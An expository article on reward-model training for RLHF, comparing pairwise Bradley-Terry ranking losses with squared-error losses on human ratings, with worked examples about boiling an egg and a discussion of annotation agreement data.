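# Pairwise ranking losses and squared-error losses for training reward models

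## What a reward model is and how its score is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating the response's quality. Language model developers use one when no simple program can tell good responses from bad ones and paying people to judge every response would cost too much. People judge thousands or tens of thousands of responses, and the network learns to predict those judgments. It can then score new responses cheaply.

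Training a reward model reduces a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. With a pairwise ranking loss, training takes two responses to the same prompt and pushes the score of the one people preferred above the score of the other. With a squared-error loss, it takes one response and a number, and pushes the response's score towards that number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, relies mostly on pairs. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, treats the pairwise loss as standard.

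### Tokens, prefixes and policies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early experiment on learning from human judgments, used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A sampling program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text marker. The user's text is the prompt, x, and the text the model adds is the response, y. A prefix is the beginning of a response, up to some token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the prefix before it.

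Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Response A is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Response B is the same sentence with "two" in place of "ten". Most people would prefer A. If asked to score each response from 0 to 1, they might give A 0.9 and B 0.2. The two responses share the prefix "Boil it for" and differ only in the next word.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy, and its action can be a single token or a whole response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) treats each token as a time step but gives a reward only for the finished summary. The reference model, written π_ref, is the policy before any reward is applied to it. In RLHF, this is usually a model already trained on example answers written by people.

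### From a language model to a single number

Nearly all reward models of this type begin as language models. A transformer, the standard architecture, holds a vector of numbers for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. In a language model, a last layer called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores are converted into next-token probabilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a reward model made by removing this layer and training the rest of the network to output a single number.

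The replacement layer multiplies each entry of the final vector by a learned weight and adds up the products, so the reward is r(x, y) = φ · e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the vector and φ is the list of weights. This layer is very small compared with the rest of the network. In the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the vector had 1,280 entries, while the whole network had 774 million parameters. They set the new weights at random and took everything else from the pretrained model, because scoring text requires the ability to understand it. Training then adjusts the whole network along with the new layer, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes for the pairwise case. The reward model can be a different size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation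 and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

The transformer produces one vector per position, and reward models usually compute the score from the vector at the last token. These transformers use causal masking, which means the vector at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The last token's vector is therefore the only one that depends on the entire response.

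The same restriction lets a model score every prefix in a single pass, by running the linear layer at every position. The score at "for" in response A equals the score at "for" in response B, since neither can depend on what follows. Appending a token also leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, so a program can store and reuse them. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), which presents a method for steering text while a model writes it, relies on this. When scoring k candidate tokens at each of m steps, a model that starts afresh each time processes a number of tokens proportional to k × m², while a causally masked model that reuses stored vectors processes a number proportional to k × m. With 20 candidates and 100 steps, reuse reduces the total from about 100,000 tokens to 2,000, not counting the prompt.

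A network may output a score for a prefix without having been trained to make that score accurate. One of the reward models in *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use tools, outputs a value at every token, but its loss applies only at a special marker after the finished response and does not directly train the earlier values. In contrast, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one reward model to predict after every token whether a solution would turn out correct, and another to predict this only at the end. The model that predicted at every token learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better.

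### Where the score goes

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, separates methods that change the language model's weights from methods that don't. RLHF is one of the methods that change them. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, for years most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Once training ends, the policy runs without the reward model.

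Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The program samples N complete responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each maths problem and kept the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter.

Reward-guided decoding also keeps the language model frozen, but it uses the score at every token. In Deng and Raffel's version, the program takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each to the prefix, and has the reward model score the k results. It then adds β times each score to that token's log-probability and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A higher β, the guidance strength, gives the score more influence. After "Boil it for", the candidates would include "ten" and "two", and a useful reward model would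 have to favor "ten" before either sentence was complete. The usual design needs one call to the reward model for every candidate, a requirement that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to remove in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*.

### The KL-penalised objective

If RLHF only maximized mean reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or split it among several if they tied. Barring ties, it would answer the egg question with the same words every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that this collapse follows from the objective itself, so even a flawless reward model would not prevent it.

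The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps it close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent. In the story-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

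For a given prompt x, the objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the mean reward of responses y drawn from π. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the mean of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a larger β penalizes departures from the reference model less.

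This problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability, π_ref(y | x), multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, exp(β × r(x, y)), and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of this product over all possible responses, so the new probabilities add up to one.

The meaning of β differs from paper to paper, which causes confusion. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses β as above, so that it has the same role as the guidance strength in decoding. Most of the RLHF literature uses β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, has exp(r/β) in the solution, so a larger β means the reward has less influence.

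The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact version. Taking logarithms of the solution and averaging over responses drawn from any policy π, one finds that the objective equals

(1/β) × log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique maximizer.

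In the egg example, suppose that the reference model only ever writes A or B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and that the rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.4 × exp(0.9) ≈ 0.98 and 0.6 × exp(0.2) ≈ 0.73, and dividing by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.57. With β = 5, A has a probability of about 0.96, and as β shrinks towards zero, the probability returns to 0.4. The rewards affect this probability only through their gap of 0.7, because the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × 0.7). Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing, since the extra factor cancels on division by Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

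The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and finds that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. This reading is helpful because it shows that training and decoding can share the same target. RLHF adjusts the network's weights to bring the policy close to π_β, while decoding methods keep the original weights and try to draw samples that look as if they came from π_β.

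Neither can compute π_β directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens alone. Reward-guided decoding avoids this sum by normalising over the candidates for one token at a time. But the formula for π_β contains only the rewards of finished responses, and the token-by-token rule uses the scores of prefixes instead. Rashid and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it is unclear whether the resulting text follows π_β, even approximately. That depends on how the reward model's score for a prefix should be interpreted.

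### Two training tasks

For the egg question, training on pairs takes the prompt, both responses and the fact that someone preferred A, and adjusts the network so that A's score rises relative to B's. Training on scores takes the prompt, response A and its mark of 0.9, and adjusts the network so that its output is close to that mark, either at the last token only or at every prefix.

A pairwise ranking loss and a squared-error loss could both produce a reward model that ranks response A above response B, which would be enough for best-of-N selection between the two. The scores themselves could still differ. A network trained on pairs could score A and B at 3.1 and 2.4, or at −7.0 and −7.7, and its loss on this pair would be the same because the difference is 0.7 in both cases. A network that had fitted marks of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B would return those numbers. The losses can also treat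 unfinished responses differently. After the shared prefix "Boil it for", a loss computed only on finished responses sets no target for the output. A loss that compares the output at every prefix with the final mark pulls it towards 0.9 whenever A comes up in training and towards 0.2 whenever B does. What information about a response does each kind of training put into the score, and what can the score be used for as a result?

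## Asking annotators for comparisons or for scores

What developers ask annotators for largely determines which loss they can use. The scores of 0.9 and 0.2 for the two egg answers work with either loss, because they also rank A above B. If an annotator says only that A is better than B, developers can use a pairwise ranking loss but have no target scores for a squared-error loss.

Annotators usually give scores on a Likert scale, a short series of ordered steps such as 1 to 5. Researchers use the same name for graded comparisons, whose steps run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A rating is a score for one response, while a comparison involves at least two.

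### How RLHF came to rely on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons into RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on contractors' judgments. The contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each, then picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues chose this format mainly because they had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

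They also removed human inconsistency by replacing the annotator with a program that knew the true reward. In one version, the program named the better clip. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total reward, and the network fitted those totals with squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the totals contain more information. They thought the likely cause was that rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard to fit. On the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Because a program supplied every label, these results are evidence about training signals, not about people. They may not carry over to scores on a five-point scale, which cannot vary in size as the robot rewards did.

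Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019. Their annotators read four continuations of a text and picked the best, so they judged more responses for each prompt they read. The researchers explain in a footnote that they didn't ask for scores because, in early experiments, people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. The comparisons were also noisy. When the researchers judged the same sets of four for sentiment and for summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summaries.

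Stiennon and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues had trained a reward model for summaries in 2019 on human ratings of about 2,500 summaries. Stiennon's team collected comparisons instead, and justified the decision in one footnote citing *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), a paper on evaluating chatbots. The team's annotators compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence, but the loss used only which summary they preferred.

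The InstructGPT annotators gave both kinds of label. They rated each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings. They say they had annotators rank this many responses at once to collect comparisons faster, since ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. They follow the earlier work in using comparisons.

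These reasons concern what people can do consistently or quickly, and none of the four papers argues that a comparison carries more information than an accurate score would. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 RLHF course, Lambert reports that almost everyone nevertheless trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. He calls the pairwise format a convention and lists thumbs-up labels, marks on single passages and written critiques as less common alternatives.

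### Shared standards

Annotators differ in how generously they score. If a lenient annotator scores one egg answer and a strict annotator scores the other, the difference between the scores reflects the annotators as well as the answers. When one annotator compares both answers, a constant leniency applies to both and cancels out. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), another paper on evaluating chatbots, describes comparison as a local judgment because it does not require annotators to keep to the same standard from one item to the next.

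Li and colleagues showed people two whole conversations side by side, asked which speaker was better in some respect, and compared the results with ratings that earlier researchers had published for the same chatbots. The two methods mostly ranked the chatbots alike. On one task, 8 pairings of chatbots differed significantly under comparisons and 6 under ratings. On another task, which asked how engaging the speakers were, 5 of 9 pairings differed significantly under ratings, but only 3 did under comparisons of the same kind of conversation. All 9 did when people compared conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself. Comparisons therefore had an advantage in some cases but not all. These results also concern averages over many judgments of a whole system, whereas a reward model learns from judgments of single responses, often one judgment for each.

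Annotators can also learn to share a scale, with some effort. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team clarified its guidelines as problems came up, and its contractor had people review each annotation at least twice. Together, the team and the contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other because this gave better calibrated scores, so the ratings already involve some comparison.

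### What only a score records

A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good. If one answer said to hard-boil an egg for two minutes and another said one minute, an annotator might reasonably prefer the first, although both leave the yolk runny. Rating each answer would show that both fail. Stiennon and colleagues used ratings to measure how good their summaries were. Annotators gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from their best model and to 23% of the summaries written by people. To keep the ratings consistent, the instructions described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 look like.

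Ratings also let annotators score several qualities separately. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a model trained only on which response won may learn to reward length instead of quality, because longer responses tend to be more helpful, and that separate verbosity ratings help it distinguish the two. Even after filtering, however, annotators agreed far less on coherence, complexity and verbosity than on helpfulness.

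The need to record ties is a weaker argument for scores, because comparisons can allow ties too. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and trained the network to give each clip an equal chance of being preferred. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to record ties but dropped them from training. However, a tie does not show whether the two responses are both good or both bad.

Scores can be compared across prompts only if annotators apply comparable standards to them, so that a 3 for an egg recipe means the same as a 3 for a poem. Li and colleagues warn that the first systems an annotator sees influence their later ratings, so ratings from different papers are generally not comparable. Scores are at least intended to put responses to different prompts on a common scale, unlike comparisons within a prompt.

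### The same responses, rated and compared

The most direct evidence comes from annotators who gave both scores and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released comparisons that they had collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After rating two responses, each annotator chose one of six options, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero because the team wanted to stop annotators from staying neutral. Annotators could instead choose a seventh option, that neither response was valid, which is an absolute judgment rather than a comparison.

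To measure agreement, the team used quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the mean squared distance between two annotators' labels for the same item. D_chance is the distance one would expect if they drew labels at random, each label as often as it occurs in the data. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two HelpSteer2 papers report it at several stages:

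| Stage | Comparisons | Helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 | 0.465 |
| Clearer guidelines, reviews, three closest annotators | no separate figure | 0.706 |
| Without items on which those three still differed widely | 0.843 | 0.791 |
| Without pairs whose average preference rounds to zero | 0.878 | no such step |

Much of the rise comes from the filtering, so the final figures, 0.878 against 0.791, support comparisons less strongly than they seem to. Between three and five people compared each pair, and the team kept the three labels closest together. If five people answer −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, the closest three are 1, 1 and 2. The pair then enters the data as a slight preference for the second response with near-perfect agreement, and the answers of the two people who preferred the first response are dropped.

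The next step removed the 10% of pairs on which even the closest three labels spanned more than two points. The ratings went through a similar filter with the same limit. Two points is half the range of the rating scale, 0 to 4, but only a third of the range of the comparison scale, −3 to 3, so the filter was stricter for comparisons. Finally, the team dropped the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero, many of them pairs on which annotators had disagreed about the winner. This lowers D_observed. It also raises D_chance, because the remaining labels lie further from the middle. Kappa would go up even if people agreed no better on the remaining pairs.

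A kappa computed after filtering measures agreement only on the labels that remain. The unfiltered figures better indicate how well a new annotator would agree with the others, and they are nearly equal for comparisons and scores. Filtering may still be worthwhile if it produces a better reward model, but Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts at filtering generally made the reward model less accurate, and that it was better to include even low-confidence comparisons than to omit them.

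Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They take this as evidence that comparisons reveal smaller differences than ratings do. Some of these preferences are probably due to chance, though, since annotators had to choose a side. If three annotators chose at random between two equally good responses, all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and keeping only the closest three would then produce a unanimous preference.

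Conversely, in 7.4% of all pairs the helpfulness ratings differed but the average preference was zero. Overall, ratings distinguished between the two responses in about 73% of pairs, and comparisons did so in about 78%. The correlation between the preference and the difference in ratings was 0.90. That figure probably overstates how well independent ratings and comparisons would match, because the same people compared the responses just after rating them.

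### Order and wording

Comparisons add the risk that presentation order sways the answer, but the HelpSteer2 data show no sign that comparing made human annotators more prone to this bias than rating did. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Their ratings favored the second response by about as much, giving it the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Either the second responses were slightly better, or seeing a response last helped it in both formats.

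Position bias appears to be a greater risk when a language model does the comparing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who put the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges at 25% to 75%. A developer can show an AI judge each pair in both orders and discard answers that change, but this takes twice as many model calls.

The wording of the question matters as well. Li and colleagues had about 20 people compare the same two conversations under each of several phrasings. When asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 86.7% gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when asked which speaker was more boring to talk to. The exact figures mean little with so few people and one pair of conversations, but the gap is larger than most of the differences between rating and comparing in these studies.

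### Converting one kind of label into the other

Ratings can easily be turned into pairs by taking two responses to the same prompt and labeling the higher-rated one as preferred. Lambert gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. The conversion discards the size of the gap between the ratings and the level of both, so ratings of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.85, and 0.2 and 0.1 all produce the same label. Equal ratings produce no pair, which would remove about 27% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. If different people rated the two responses, the conversion can also record a preference that nobody holds, because one annotator was stricter than the other.

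In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that pairwise reward models did comparatively poorly when trained on pairs made from ratings, so they released comparisons that people had made directly. They attribute the result to a difference in expectations between people who rate responses one at a time and people who choose between them. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even if one is preferable.

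Converting comparisons into scores requires assumptions that cannot be derived from the labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one way to do it. Each response has a fixed quality, and each annotator perceives that quality plus a personal error, then picks whichever response seems better. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, and A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, the gap is about 0.84.

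With comparisons, the estimated gap in quality between two responses depends on how much annotators disagree about which is better. If everyone prefers response A, the estimated gap becomes infinite, however small the improvement. All annotators may notice a misspelled word in a recipe while half of them miss a wrong boiling time, so the share who prefer a response measures how obvious its advantage is, not necessarily how much it matters.

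Even if we knew the exact gap between two responses' scores, we couldn't recover the scores themselves, because adding the same number to both leaves the gap unchanged. For the same reason, we can't use comparisons within one prompt to tell how its responses rank against responses to another. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue for comparisons across prompts, which would put the scores on a common scale. But an annotator would then have to decide whether an egg recipe is better as a recipe than a poem is as a poem, which requires the kind of shared standard that comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

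In practice, training data rarely includes a percentage to convert. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate a separate score for each. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, which, as Sun and colleagues point out, is far too little to score each response separately. A reward model can learn from such data only because it uses the same network to compute every score from the text, so a comparison of two egg recipes also changes the scores of recipes nobody has compared.

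## Training on pairs of preferred and non-preferred responses

To train on a comparison, the network scores both responses, and the loss is high if the preferred response scores lower than the other, or only slightly higher. The Bradley-Terry loss for one labelled pair is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the preferred response, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, r_w − r_l.

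### From annotator noise to a loss

The formula follows from the account of annotators' choices that Sun and colleagues spell out, in which an annotator perceives each response's fixed quality r plus a personal error b. The annotator picks A over B when

r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B

or, after rearranging, when b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B. The share of annotators who pick A is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below r_A − r_B. The Bradley-Terry model takes this difference to follow the standard logistic distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exactly σ(t). So

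P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Differences of this kind arise when the errors are independent and follow Gumbel distributions (lopsided bell curves) with the same spread. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological argument from 1967 for Gumbel errors. The errors often follow a Gumbel distribution if a person's impression of an item is the strongest of many small stimuli, whereas they are close to normal if the impression is the average of those stimuli.

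Assuming normal (Gaussian) errors gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ in place of the sigmoid. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Doubling the score gap at which each model predicts that 80% of people prefer A raises the prediction to 94.1% under the Bradley-Terry model and 95.4% under Thurstone's. Tripling it raises the predictions to 98.5% and 99.4%. The models differ more in how they treat a wrong label. When the response labelled as preferred scores far below the other, the slope of Thurstone's loss keeps growing with the size of the gap, while the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss never exceeds 1, so a few mislabelled pairs distort training less under Bradley-Terry.

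The last step, maximum likelihood, is to choose the network weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum that serves as the loss to minimize. If a reward model scores the two egg answers at 3.1 and 2.4, it predicts that 67% of people prefer A, and the loss when an annotator does prefer A is −log 0.668 ≈ 0.40. Some papers write the same loss as log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)), and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the two forms are equal.

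Suppose eight out of ten annotators prefer response A to response B. The mean loss is then −0.8 × log σ(d) − 0.2 × log σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. It is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, which means d is about 1.39. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

### Learning from responses compared once

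A typical dataset with N responses has only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound under which estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates: for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A response that wins its only comparison violates this condition, and its estimated score would be infinite.

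A reward model avoids the problem because it doesn't learn a separate score for each response. Its last layer computes r = φ · e, where e is the response's vector, so the scores of the two responses in a pair differ by φ · (e_w − e_l). If those vectors were fixed, training would be ordinary logistic regression on their difference, a method statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1973. The unknowns would be the entries of φ, and the model used by Ziegler and colleagues had 1,280 of them. Every pair would help estimate all the entries, which is how a comparison of two egg recipes can change the scores of other recipes.

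Sun and colleagues prove that, with this approach, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof covers a small network that takes fixed vectors as input, and it assumes that the true probabilities vary smoothly with those vectors and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + D)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and D is the length of the vector. With D = 1,280 and s = 10, ten times as many comparisons would lower this term by less than 2%. The theorem therefore can't explain why tens of thousands of pairs are enough in practice. A likely reason is that pretraining has already arranged the vectors so that a few directions account for most of what people care about.

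### What one training step does

Write d for the gap r_w − r_l. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The quantity 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make, and it acts as the pair's weight in training:

| Gap d | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Weight 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
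| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose a program could adjust the two scores directly, with a step size of 0.1. At a gap of −1, it would raise the preferred response's score by 0.073 and lower the other's by the same amount, changing the gap to about −0.85. At a gap of 2, each score would move by only 0.012. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates, rather than those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

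Real training adjusts the network's weights instead of the scores. The last layer's weights, φ, change by the step size times (1 − σ(d))(e_w − e_l). The weights in the rest of the network also change, which changes the vectors e_w and e_l.

### Gaps that keep growing

The loss falls as the gap widens but never reaches zero. If a network ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by 5 lowers the loss on every pair. For example, a gap of 2 becomes 10, and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.00005. Multiplying again lowers it further, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves the same result for two related losses that use graded preferences.

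Conflicting labels stop the score gap from growing indefinitely, as in the example where eight out of ten annotators chose A and the loss was lowest at a gap of 1.39. But most datasets contain one label per pair, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. It can then learn a gap of 10 from a single label, which implies odds of about 22,000 to 1 that people prefer the first response.

The simplest restraint is to stop training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once. Another restraint is a penalty on the size of the scores, such as λ(r_w² + r_l²). With λ = 0.01 and two scores centred on zero, the gap for a single pair settles at about 3.4, where the gradients of the penalty and the loss cancel. A penalty on the square of the pair's mean, (r_w + r_l)/2, keeps the scores centred near zero but doesn't limit the gap, since raising one score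 and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the mean unchanged.

Label smoothing limits the gap between the two responses' rewards by treating each label as wrong with a small probability α. With α = 0.1, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the gap is log 9 ≈ 2.2.

Limiting the scores doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing so on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs on which a reward model should score the better response higher. Their plain Bradley-Terry model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, averaged 72.25% across the benchmark's four categories. It averaged 72.23% with a penalty on the size of scores across each batch, and 69.95% with label smoothing.

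### Several ranked responses to one prompt

Ranking K responses to a prompt yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The InstructGPT team, whose annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, found that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine responses the model would train on the same text eight times at different points in that pass.

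The team instead kept all pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses:

L = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

The sum runs over all pairs from that prompt. The model then updates once per prompt and no longer overfits, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improves considerably. This also reduces computation, because the network processes each response only once. Nine responses require 9 passes, compared with 72 if the network processed both members of all 36 pairs separately. Lambert points out that averaging also prevents prompts with many ranked responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

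The loss treats pairs from one ranking as independent, but they are not. Six independent comparisons among four responses could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are consistent rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, which Lambert describes as an alternative, gives a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the annotator as picking the best response from all K, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

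### Strength of preference and ties

The plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Several variants use the strength of a preference, or allow ties:

| Variant | Loss at gap d | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | none: larger is always better |
| Margin m | −log σ(d − m) | none: larger is always better |
| Scaled by m | −m × log σ(d) | none: larger is always better |
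| Soft label p | −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Ties allowed, one response wins | −log σ(d − log k) | none: larger is always better |
| Ties allowed, responses tie | −log(1 − σ(d − log k) − σ(−d − log k)) | 0 |

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preferences running from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a pair whose preferred response scores 2 points higher has the same loss (1.313) and weight (0.731) as a pair whose preferred response scores 1 point lower under the plain loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues observe that this assumes the gap should be at least as large as the margin. A developer must therefore decide in advance how large a score gap each verbal label should require. Lambert says Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after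 finding that it helped less at larger scale.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, avoid strength labels by computing the margin from the reward model. They keep the model's ability to predict text, and set the margin to the negative log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. They assume that the model can rank a pair more reliably when it assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On role-playing dialogues, their full method ranked preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley-Terry model, but it also added training data that the model had labelled itself. Because the log-probabilities are summed over tokens, a long rejected response also tends to produce a large margin whatever its quality.

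Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference, m. They compare this to repeating a pair in the data, so a "much better" pair with m = 3 counts as three "slightly better" pairs. The scaled loss sets no minimum gap between the rewards of the two responses. If one annotator finds A much better and two find B slightly better, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that A is better is 3/5, although most annotators chose B.

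Soft labels convert the strength of a preference into a probability that the preferred response is better. In one scheme, the four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest, become 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This keeps the scores finite, but it treats the strength of one person's preference as the share of people who would agree. The two can differ. If one response contains a trivial misspelling, for example, everyone may prefer the other, but only slightly.

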